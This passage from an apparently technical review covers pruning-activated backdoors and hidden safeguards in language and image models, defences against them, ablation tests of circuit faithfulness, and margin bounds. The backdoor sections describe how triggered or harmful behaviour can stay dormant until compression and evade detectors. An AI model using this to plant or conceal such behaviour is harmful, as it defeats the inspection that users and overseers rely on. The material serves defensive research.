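| Qwen, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that particular low-scoring weights can determine what a model does. Both versions restore the same number of weights from the bottom of a ranking and leave 45% of the model deleted. Yet compliance in Llama fell to 1.3% in one version and only to 35.7% in the other, so the difference depends on which weights were restored rather than how many.

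The guess missed part of the correction because training the correction had raised the scores of the weights involved. They still ranked low enough for pruning to delete them, but many were presumably no longer at the very bottom. The guessed weights probably overlap with those that hold the correction, which would explain why the guess helped at all. Someone inspecting a tampered model for a hidden safeguard will therefore not necessarily find it in the weights that look least important.

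A third version, with a random 5% of the deleted weights restored, would have made the comparison cleaner. The experiment also covered only harmful compliance. And 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is still several hundred million weights, so the result doesn't show that a few small weights can control a model. Above all, these weights mattered so much because someone had trained the rest of the model to misbehave without them. The experiment shows that a model can be deliberately trained this way, but not how often ordinary training has the same effect.

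### The same effect with magnitude alone

In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) hid a safeguard against a backdoor in image classifiers, using weight magnitude as the only criterion. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, which here was a pattern added to the picture. In the ten networks they prepared, the trigger had almost no effect until someone applied 2:4 pruning, which keeps the two largest of every four neighbouring weights.

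With one version of the method, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer for an average of 3.7% of images before pruning and 99.9% after. Accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 92.5% to 93.4%, so someone checking only average accuracy would have concluded that deleting half the weights improved the networks.

Established defences failed when Guo and colleagues applied them to the full networks. Two detection methods never identified the attacker's chosen class, which is understandable because they look for signs of a working backdoor and the full networks did not have one. A third method removes channels that are unusually sensitive to their input, but the trigger still worked on at least 96.9% of images after 2:4 pruning. Training the pruned networks further on clean images did not remove the backdoor either.

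The sparsity at which such behaviour appears depends on the network's design. Evans and Tanner used plain magnitude pruning to activate backdoors, and in MobileNetV2, a compact image network, this worked reliably only after they had pruned half of the weights.

### Defences and their cost

Users normally run Wanda and SparseGPT on a sample of general text. Egashira and colleagues instead used harmful requests paired with refusals. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this reduced harmful compliance from 36.0% to 0.1% in Llama, from 89.3% to 1.0% in OLMo and from 86.7% to 3.7% in Qwen. The pruned models lost a further 3.6 points on average on the benchmarks.

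The same sample barely helped with Wanda. Compliance went from 92.3% to 93.3% in Llama, from 80.7% to 86.7% in OLMo and from 93.0% to 90.3% in Qwen. Wanda does not adjust the remaining weights, so only SparseGPT could use the sample to rebuild the refusals.

Wanda's failure suggests that the correction was the sum of a great many small contributions. If the correction had depended on inputs that are large only for harmful requests, a sample full of such requests should have raised the scores of its weights and saved them from deletion, but apparently it did not.

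A user has to guess the planted behaviour to choose the right sample. Egashira and colleagues tested this defence only against harmful compliance, and examples of refusals would not obviously protect against an inserted company name.

Putting the right weights back would be a better defence, since it reduced compliance to between 0% and 14% in all six tests, but it requires the original model's pruning scores. A user who has the original model can calculate those scores, but could also prune that model directly.

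Guo and colleagues recommend checking models for backdoors before and after compression and any further training. An ordinary safety test of the pruned model would be enough to detect behaviour that needs no trigger, such as the harmful compliance in the table above, but it could miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

### Harm in the discarded part

A sparse account that misses a safeguard hidden in the small weights makes the full model look less safe than it is. Missing hidden harm is worse for anyone who relies on the account for reassurance, because the model then looks safer than it is.

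The classic evidence for hidden harm comes from *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), which tested a defence on three networks with backdoors. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as a person chosen by the attacker. A spoken digit recognition network gave the wrong digit when the audio contained a particular noise. A traffic sign recognition network misclassified signs that had a sticky note on them.

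Liu and colleagues recorded how active each unit in one late layer was on clean data. They then removed units, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data fell by about 4 percentage points. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Network | Before | Quiet units removed | Network also retrained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 2% |
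| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 29% |

The backdoors therefore depended largely on units that contributed little to normal performance. An explanation of the face network that ignored those units would have described a network without a backdoor. (The figures for traffic signs are harder to reduce, because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.)

Retraining on clean data without removing any units was much less reliable. The trigger still worked 44% of the time for digits and 92% for traffic signs. A unit that is inactive on clean data receives no gradient from it, so retraining leaves its weights unchanged.

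This experiment pruned units by their activity, not by the magnitude of their weights, so it does not show that the backdoors sat in small weights. A unit with large weights can be inactive on clean data if it responds only to a pattern that clean data never contains, and pruning by magnitude might have kept it.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted triggered behaviour in a few language-model neurons that barely matter in ordinary use. A detector that needed no clean copy for comparison flagged 91.4% of the altered models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%.

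Looking for the least active units won't find a backdoor that shares its units with normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can create this overlap deliberately, but it can also arise without any attempt to evade pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors in spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The poisoned training examples had correct labels, so the networks learned the trigger with the same neurons they used for clean examples. Removing the least active neurons left the backdoor's success rate unchanged in three cases and lowered it by at most 28 points in the others.

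A direct test of hidden harm in small weights would take a model whose harmful behaviour depends only on its lowest-magnitude weights, remove those weights, and check whether the behaviour disappears. No published experiment seems to have done this. The hidden safeguards make such harm plausible, because they show that low-scoring weights can switch a model between complying and refusing, and the arithmetic is the same whichever of the two is harmful. This is still an extrapolation, since those weights had to restore a behaviour that the original models already had.

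### Where backdoors sit among the weights

The closest experiments delete small weights from models with ordinary backdoors, which nobody had placed in small weights on purpose. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the smallest weights from image classifiers in rounds, retraining between rounds on data that still contained the poisoned examples. The networks kept both their accuracy and their backdoors with up to 90% of their weights removed. With more than 99% removed, one network's accuracy fell to 11.38%, close to guessing among ten classes, but the trigger still worked 94.49% of the time.

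These two figures alone are weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because a network that always gave the attacker's answer would score about 10% and 100%. But Chen and colleagues also reconstructed a trigger from the pruned network, and it worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.0% for one reconstructed from the full network. The few large weights that remained therefore contained information about the backdoor, though retraining on poisoned data could have moved some of it there.

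The results for language models are less clear. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and pruned them in five ways, including by magnitude and at random. Deleting half of the individual weights reduced the success of one type of backdoor, which made models stop refusing harmful requests, from about 21% to 2%. But scores on MMLU exam questions also fell from about 58% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that damaged may be unable to give a harmful answer with or without a backdoor.

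Removing whole attention heads or MLP layers separated the same backdoor from general ability more clearly. At 50% sparsity, its success rate fell to about 10% and 7%, while the models kept roughly three quarters of their MMLU score. A different backdoor, which made answers strongly negative in tone, weakened only about as fast as general ability. Hughes and colleagues do not report magnitude and random pruning separately, so their results cannot show whether either backdoor depended on small weights in particular.

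*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) counts the neurons whose weights are mostly tiny, but warns that these counts do not show that the neurons are inactive. In a tampered version of the language model Phi-2, the planted output survived the removal of the least active 1% of neurons. The weights had changed little overall from the original, so a comparison based on the average change would have missed the one row that stood out by more than 200 standard deviations.

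Prominent traces like this are common when an attacker doesn't try to avoid them. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 12 common backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that the attacks left prominent neurons, which defences that inspect the weights could find and remove. But attackers can make backdoors less concentrated.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured weight size directly. They removed an image network's filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern, one at a time to see whether normal performance or the backdoor suffered. Some filters served both. Most of those that served the backdoor had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to normal performance, probably because weight decay shrinks weights that don't help reduce the training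 loss, and the backdoor helps reduce it on poisoned data.

A magnitude threshold would therefore usually keep such a backdoor, and the sparse account would include it. But Li and colleagues also found that some more advanced attacks produce backdoor filters with smaller weights. These filters are hard to distinguish from the redundant ones that a magnitude threshold discards.

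## Ablation tests of whether a sparse circuit is faithful

Researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything else from the model and checking whether the circuit can still do the task. If it can, the circuit is sufficient, but it may not be faithful, because the original model may do the task in another way, using parts that the circuit leaves out.

### What takes the place of a removed part

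Removing (or ablating) a unit means replacing its value with another, because later layers still take that value as input. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over some collection of text, and resampling uses the value the unit took on another input.

Suppose a unit has the value 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later unit computes ReLU(x − 7) from that value. The later unit then outputs 0 or 3, with an average of 1.5. Zero ablation of the first unit makes the later unit always output 0. Mean ablation sets x to 5, a value the first unit never takes, and the later unit again always outputs 0. With resampling, the later unit still outputs 0 and 3 equally often, but its output no longer depends on the current input.

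Now suppose the first unit always has the value 10. Zero ablation changes the later unit's output from 3 to 0, while mean ablation and resampling change nothing. Zero ablation would therefore include the first unit in the circuit, and the other two methods would leave it out.

| Ablation | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 is a neutral value for the unit |
| Mean | Only departures from the average carry information, and later layers respond normally to the average |
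| Resampling | The other input lacks the information that the task needs but is otherwise typical |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a fourth method, which replaces a part with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. The resulting circuits were smaller and had lower loss than those found with earlier methods. The method avoids the damage that an unsuitable constant can cause, but the constant is one more thing fitted to the task.

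The choice of ablation method can also change the task a circuit has to perform. Language models can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". According to *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a circuit found with zero ablation has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. If researchers instead replace activations with their averages over prompts of the same kind, those averages already encode that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the two names. The post identifies six ways in which such experiments vary and retests three published circuits, two of which were much less faithful than originally reported.

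The choice of ablation can also change comparisons between models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) measured circuits in image transformers before and after pruning. With mean ablation, the circuits of two pruned models were larger than those of the unpruned one. When activations were instead replaced with those from other images, the difference remained for the model at 70% sparsity but not for the one at 90%.

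Resampling can be a lenient or a strict test, depending on where the replacement values come from. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model has to remember whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. They paired prompts that differed in the variable's type but not its name. Swapping activations within a pair can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, because the name is the same in both prompts. These swaps easily gave good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits. Drawing replacement values from the whole training distribution was a much harder test for the circuits than mean ablation.

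### Self-repair

Removing an important part of a model can have little effect because other parts compensate, which is called self-repair. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a well-known case in 2022, using the task with Mary and John. In GPT-2 Small, a few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads that normally contribute little copied the name instead. This test makes the heads that copy the name in the intact model look unimportant, and removing only the backup heads would make those look unimportant too.

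Removing parts both separately and together can reveal whether they compensate for each other, but the scale of measurement matters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) removed two parts of a small language model that help it predict a closing angle bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 54.7% to 15.8% without one part, to 24.3% without the other and to 4.6% without both. The separate losses add up to 69 percentage points, but the joint loss is only 50, as if each part partly compensated for the other.

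This is misleading, because a probability that is already low has little room to fall. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the separate losses are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.18, and the joint loss is 3.22. The two parts therefore seem to contribute independently, without self-repair.

### Models trained with few connections

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to isolate because many units take part in every task. Gao and colleagues trained transformers with nearly all weights at zero on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

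This is a magnitude threshold, but the model adapts to it during training. The finished model has no discarded small weights in which behaviour could hide, and no interference weights either, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The remaining question is whether behaviour can hide in the nonzero weights that a circuit leaves out.

Gao and colleagues extract a circuit for a task by choosing which nodes to keep. A node is a single unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.

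1. They give each node an adjustable number that switches it on or off. A node that is off stays at its average over the training text, for all prompts and all tokens.
2. They adjust these numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node they keep. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so they use the gradient of a smooth curve in its place.
3. They then look for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They also rescale and shift the final logits to get the best fit, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

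Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Performance on a task was preserved when everything outside its circuit was held at average values, so the circuits were sufficient. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary.

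The necessity test shows that the full model uses the nodes for something, and the sufficiency test shows that the nodes can do the task on their own. Even together, the two tests don't show that the nodes do the same thing in the full model as they do in isolation.

Predictions about the full model are better evidence. One circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a Python list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues gave the unpruned model long nested lists, and both it and dense models of similar ability made the predicted mistake.

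### Circuits that do not match the full model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But Drori also found four signs that the circuits did not match what the full models do.

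The clearest sign comes from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the real task, the model completes "when rita went to the woods," with "she" and uses "he" for male names. In the nonsense version, the correct word is "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

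The larger size is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, but 30 nodes is still very few. The result is less surprising given the number of candidate circuits. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 4 × 10⁸⁷ sets of 30, and a search over them can combine existing nodes into a new mechanism. Other methods that search for the best-scoring circuit may do the same. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, describes one such method, which treats finding a circuit as an optimisation problem.

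In the real pronoun task, the circuit lacked an important attention pattern, in which a head in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit included none of the nodes that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other tokens. Someone who read only the circuit would not learn that this head attends strongly to the name in the full model.

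Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the full model. One node had negative values for female names in the circuit but positive values for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model, so it could not have helped the full model choose between a question mark and a full stop.

The last sign that a circuit is unfaithful is that it behaves differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right answer is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first name. During the search, the two names always had different genders, so two rules worked equally well: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. The rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model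 gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori ran the search from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits scored close to 0 on the same-gender prompts, so they followed the second rule.

The circuits therefore left out computation that determines the full model's answers, and good scores on the original prompts gave no warning of it.

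Drori used zero ablation, however, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits in these models. With mean ablation, the circuits for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes, and Drori thinks they may have been more faithful. A researcher who replied to the post had generally found that mean ablation gave smaller circuits. The models and tasks also differed, so the results don't show that the published Python circuits are wrong. Drori blames the method for finding circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

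### How normalisation amplifies what is left

The normalisation layers explain part of how such small circuits can score so well. If pruning makes the residual stream shorter, the last of these layers magnifies whatever remains. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. In the full model, 20 units each add 1 in the direction that favours the right answer. Everything else in the stream forms a perpendicular vector of length 100. The total length is √(20² + 100²), or about 102.
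2. Normalisation rescales the stream to a length of 32. The part that favours the right answer becomes 20 × 32/102, or about 6.3.
3. Pruning keeps only two of the 20 units and shrinks the perpendicular vector to a length of 10. The total length is now about 10.2.
4. Normalisation again rescales the stream to 32, so the part that favours the right answer becomes 2 × 32/10.2, which is also about 6.3.

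If 6.3 is the margin over a single rival answer, the right answer has a probability of 99.8% in both cases. The circuit appears to explain the whole prediction, even though it contains a tenth of the units that support that prediction. Entropy neurons, described earlier, use the same mechanism in reverse. They lengthen the stream, which makes all the logits smaller.

To prevent this amplification, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved its normalisation factors and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the two remaining units would then contribute only 0.63, giving a probability of 65%, and the search would have to keep more units. The circuits did become much larger at any given loss.

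Freezing the factors did not reliably make the circuits faithful. In the larger of two models, the circuits generalised better to prompts with two names of the same gender, but in the smaller model they generalised worse. Drori had no explanation for this difference and noted that it could partly reflect the settings chosen for each search.

### The defence of mean ablation, and later work

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation can push a model into unnatural states, but argue that such states should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, an incomplete circuit would usually score too low rather than too high. They also removed the circuits from the full model to check that it needed them.

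This argument works for a circuit chosen without regard to its score. A search through a huge number of circuits will find the rare ones that benefit from an unnatural state, as the nonsense task seems to show. Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful. They say that full confidence would require causal scrubbing, a stricter test that their circuits do not fully pass. To pass, a researcher must be able to replace any supposedly irrelevant node with any value it takes on ordinary text, and swap values that supposedly mean the same thing, without hurting the model's performance.

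Interpreting one weight at a time avoids the search for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single nonzero MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large sample of text. Given the most affected passages, a language model wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To pass their test, restoring the weight only where the rule applies had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere had to undo at most 25%. They also required each rule to apply to no more than half of the tokens, to exclude rules that are true almost everywhere.

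The table shows how many weights had a rule that passed when tested on text not used to write the rule. The stricter figure requires a reliably good average over ten separate samples.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

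These results support sparse training, and they don't depend on any circuit. For example, one unit that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Drori's objections don't apply because nobody chose a set of parts based on its score.

The method is least informative about weights with small effects. Removing a single weight changed the loss by amounts ranging from less than 0.000001 nats to more than 0.001. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats had reliable rules. The smallest effects could not be distinguished from measurement noise. Removing one weight at a time also misses weights that matter only in combination, and it underestimates the importance of a weight when other weights compensate for its removal. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add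 that their rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Sparse models also remain small. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

### Why removing everything at once is a weak test

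Suppose that on some input, part A adds 5 to the score of an answer, part B subtracts 5, and a circuit leaves out both.

| Removed | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A only | −5 |
| B only | +5 |

Suppose two parts outside the circuit cancel on a given input, with A adding 5 to the output and B subtracting 5. The usual test removes both, which leaves the output unchanged, so they appear unimportant. On another input, however, B might be inactive while A still adds 5, and the answer would then depend on a part that the circuit omits.

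The tampered chat models described earlier had a similar structure, with harmful behaviour in some weights and a correction that cancelled it in others.

A circuit search can exploit this kind of cancellation. According to another reply to Drori's post, a search in a large network can get almost any result with very few nodes by removing important parts whose effects cancel.

Testing random combinations helps, but not enough if the parts are small and numerous. Suppose 100 omitted parts each add 0.05 to a score and another 100 each subtract 0.05. Removing all 200 changes nothing. Removing each one with probability one half typically changes the score by about 0.35. Removing exactly the 100 negative ones raises it by 5, but a random test would essentially never pick that combination out of the 2²⁰⁰ possible ones. Finding it takes adversarial ablation, a deliberate search for the most damaging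 combination.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Goodfire, made adversarial ablation part of the method for dividing a network into parts. They published adversarial parameter decomposition in May 2026. It divides each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ + Δ

Each P is a part (Braun and colleagues call it a subcomponent) that responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. The leftover component, Δ, is whatever the parts do not reproduce, so including it makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix. Training keeps Δ as small and unimportant as possible.

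A second network estimates the causal importance of each part at every token as a number g between 0 (the part should be removable) and 1 (the part must stay). To test these estimates, Braun and colleagues multiply each part by a mask that can take any value from g to 1. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can be fully present, absent or anything in between.

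The model's predictions should stay nearly the same for every permitted choice of masks, so any subset of the unimportant parts must be removable. In the example above, A and B would both count as important, because neither can be removed without the other. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses some random masks and some found by a search that repeatedly adjusts the masks to increase the KL divergence from the original predictions. Other terms in the training loss favour few important parts at each token.

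Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, excluding the matrices that convert tokens to and from the residual stream. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 mattered at least occasionally. On average, only about 205 mattered at any one token.

When they removed the unimportant parts completely, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02 nats, depending on how they applied the importance values. The original model had passed through that range after 8% to 12% of its training. With random masks, the loss was 2.84. An adversarial search did far more damage:

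| Search steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the masked model was therefore much worse than uniform guessing, although the search had changed only parts that were supposed to be removable. Braun and colleagues say the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at that point.

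Braun and colleagues searched in two ways for the parts of a model behind its prediction of "her" after "lost" in "The princess lost her crown". The full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Six parts were enough when the test was only to remove everything else, but the search kept 150 when the circuit also had to withstand random and adversarial masks.

| Treatment of the other parts | "her", 6-part circuit | "her", 150-part circuit |
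|---|---|---|
| All removed | 89.5% | 100% |
| Random masks | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial masks | Below 0.05% | 44.3% |

The six parts make sense together. Four of them pass on to the next word the information that a princess is female, and two detect that a pronoun is likely after "lost". They also work if "lady" replaces "princess". But they leave out the parts that suppress competing predictions. The six-part circuit also gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, so the removed parts must affect the answer. The larger circuit is still incomplete, since its figure also falls under adversarial masks.

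The usual test can even misjudge the importance of a whole layer. On the prompt "< u , v >", the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 54.7%. Removing the output parts of the second attention layer at the letter v lowers this to 1.5%. Braun and colleagues removed the same parts from a circuit of 158 parts. When they also removed everything outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 100%, as if the attention layer did nothing. When they used adversarial masks instead, it fell to 2.1%, close to the full model's 1.5%.

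Braun and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published work on circuits. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, but it agrees with what Drori found using a different method.

### How strong should the adversary be?

Braun and colleagues give two reasons for requiring that any subset of the unimportant parts be removable. The first is that a weaker rule allows obviously false explanations. Someone could invent a separate part for each training example, designed to give the right output on that example, and declare all the others unimportant there. Removing all the others would reproduce the model's predictions perfectly, but the result is a lookup table with no information about how the network works. It fails the stricter rule because leaving in some of the parts invented for other examples ruins the output.

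The second reason is that explanations should combine. If one set of parts explains how the model closes brackets and another explains how it chooses pronouns, a model with both sets should do both tasks. This is guaranteed only if the parts in each set don't worsen the model's output on inputs where they are unimportant.

But an unrestricted adversary can also break a correct explanation by exploiting noise. In the decomposed model, about 9,767 live parts are unimportant at a typical token. Suppose each adds 0.001 to some score or subtracts 0.001 from it, only as a side effect of the limited space. Together they typically change the score by about 0.1. If the adversary removes all the negative ones, the rest add up to about 4.9, which is enough to change many answers. The network never uses this combination, so we learn nothing from the failure about how the network works. Braun and colleagues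 describe a theoretical case in which requiring full robustness would rule out a description they consider valid.

They suspect that much greater robustness than they achieved is possible, but have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals that people are likely to make when they study or edit the model, on the inputs they care about. This standard may suit someone who edits a model, but it is harder to apply to an investigation of rare behaviour, where nobody knows beforehand which inputs matter.

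Another option is to restrict the adversary to one set of removals for a whole batch of inputs, as the reply to Drori's post about cancelling parts recommends. Random side effects differ in sign from one input to the next, so a fixed set of removals whose side effects add up on one input has little total effect on the others. But if A always adds 5 and B always subtracts 5, removing B does the same damage on every input, and the restricted adversary will find it. The drawback is that this adversary can miss a cancellation that occurs on only a few inputs.

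Surviving a strong search is good evidence that the parts a circuit omits can be ignored on the inputs tested. Failure is harder to interpret, because the omitted parts may contain real computation or the search may have assembled a combination that no input would produce. Either could cause a divergence of 40 nats. Searching over inputs to the intact model avoids this ambiguity, because the model actually produces every effect the search finds.

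## Bounds on what the discarded weights can do

Even a strong adversarial search tries only some of the possible removals on some of the possible inputs. A bound proves that an effect cannot exceed a certain size in any case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tried. If a bound shows that deleting certain weights cannot change an answer, this holds for every arrangement of those weights that the assumptions allow. But because a bound must hold for even the worst of these arrangements, it often fails to rule out changes that would never happen.

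### From the size of a deletion to the answer

Suppose a network gives the right answer a score of 9 and the runner-up a score of 6. The margin is 3, so the answer stays the same if deleting weights closes the gap by less than 3. The size of the deletion is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights. The list of scores moves a distance of at most L times this size, where L (a Lipschitz constant) is the most the list can move per unit of deletion. This limits how far the gap can close.

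The gap can close by more than this distance, because the right answer's score can fall while the runner-up's rises. If one falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, the scores move a distance of √(1² + 1²) = √2, but the gap closes by 2, which is √2 times as much. No other movement closes the gap faster. Evans and Tanner state the result as a theorem, in which a deletion can change the answer only if

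γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Here γ is the margin, Δθ is the change in the weights and ‖Δθ‖ is its size. If the margin is larger than the right-hand side, deleting the weights cannot change the answer, whichever layers they came from.

This reasoning can greatly overestimate the change. In the earlier example of 10,000 weights of 0.001, the deletion has a size of 0.1 and L is the length of the input vector, which is 100, so the total can change by at most 10. It does change by 10 when every sign agrees, so these two numbers alone can't establish a smaller limit, but the typical change is only a hundredth as large.

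A deliberate search can easily find the worst arrangement. For networks whose later layers can be inverted locally, Evans and Tanner also derived the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen change in the output. In the fourth layer of a small test network, this minimum was 0.104, and ordinary training found a change of 0.110 that switched the network's answer.

### One image in ResNet18

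Evans and Tanner applied the margin bound to a ResNet18 image classifier that they had trained so that pruning would activate a backdoor. They chose one image, on which the full network's margin was 2.55, and removed the smallest weights.

| Weights pruned | Bound on the loss of margin | Margin after pruning | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | No |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | No |
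| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | No |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | No |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | Yes |

At 10%, the bound is smaller than the margin, so pruning cannot change the answer. From 11%, the bound exceeds the margin and no longer guarantees the same answer, but the answer does not change until 17%. By then the margin has fallen by 5.38, about 7% of the fall the bound allows.

The guarantee covers only weights that were already practically zero. The smallest 10% have a combined size of 0.0020. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so a typical deleted weight had a size of around two millionths.

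The guarantee also applies only to one image in one trained network. Evans and Tanner repeated the training five times, and at 10% sparsity the trigger worked on 41% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between runs. In some of those networks, the backdoor was evidently already active at a pruning level that was safe for the image in the table.

They also estimated L only close to the original weights, while the theorem requires an L that holds along the whole change from the original weights to the pruned ones. To estimate the strongest response, they nudged the weights slightly, measured how the scores responded, and used the result to find a direction with a stronger response, repeating this about ten times.

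The difference matters most for behaviour that someone might hide. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 2 from its large weights and −3 from many small ones. Its total is −1, so it outputs zero, and it still outputs zero after any tiny change to the weights. The unit therefore contributes nothing to an estimate of L at that point. But deleting the small weights raises the total to 2 and switches the unit on. Because L is estimated, the 10% figure is good evidence about that image but not a proof.

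### What a low-rank approximation discards

Some sparse accounts drop weak directions instead of small weights. They use the singular value decomposition described earlier, in which each piece of a matrix links an input direction vᵢ to an output direction uᵢ through a factor σᵢ. A rank-k approximation keeps the k pieces with the largest factors and discards the rest, called the tail. If only the final layer is approximated, Evans and Tanner's formula gives the exact loss of margin:

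sₖ = Σ σᵢ (δ · uᵢ)(vᵢ · z), summed over the discarded pieces (i > k)

Here z is the layer's input, and δ has a 1 for the right answer, a −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere. A discarded piece affects the margin between these two answers only if z has a component along the piece's input direction and the piece's output direction changes the two answers' scores by different amounts. The runner-up overtakes the right answer when sₖ exceeds the original margin. Ruling out every change of answer requires repeating the calculation for each other possible answer.

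Evans and Tanner trained another ResNet18 so that its backdoor would appear only when someone approximated the final layer, which has ten pieces. Discarding the weakest piece lowered a clean image's margin of 19.24 by 4.34, which left the answer unchanged. For an image with the trigger, it lowered the margin of 8.21 by 16.74, which changed the answer.

The formula also implies that, for every input, the gap between any two answers shifts by at most √2 times the largest discarded factor times the length of z. If normalisation fixes that length at 32 and the largest discarded factor is 0.05, the gap shifts by at most about 2.3 on any input. This limit holds because only the final layer changes. Changes to earlier layers also alter z, and their effects pass through all later layers.

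Evans and Tanner estimated how far the language model Phi-2, whose matrices have a full rank of 2,560, could be compressed without changing its output on a set of validation samples. A calculation that treats the later layers as locally linear gave a rank of about 1,900, and the stricter margin bound gave about 2,100. They describe the linear calculation as a tool for studying sensitivity, not a guarantee that the output stays the same.

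In their experiments on a tampered Phi-2, reducing the output matrices of all the MLP layers to rank 2,000 raised the trigger's success rate from 14% to 99.5%, even though that rank would have counted as safe under the looser estimate.

### What a guarantee for every input would need

A margin bound doesn't automatically extend to all inputs. If a classifier's scores change continuously between two images that it classifies differently, the margin must reach zero somewhere between them. Near that point, even a tiny deletion can change the answer. A guarantee must therefore either limit how far the scores move on any input or cover only inputs on which the network is confident.

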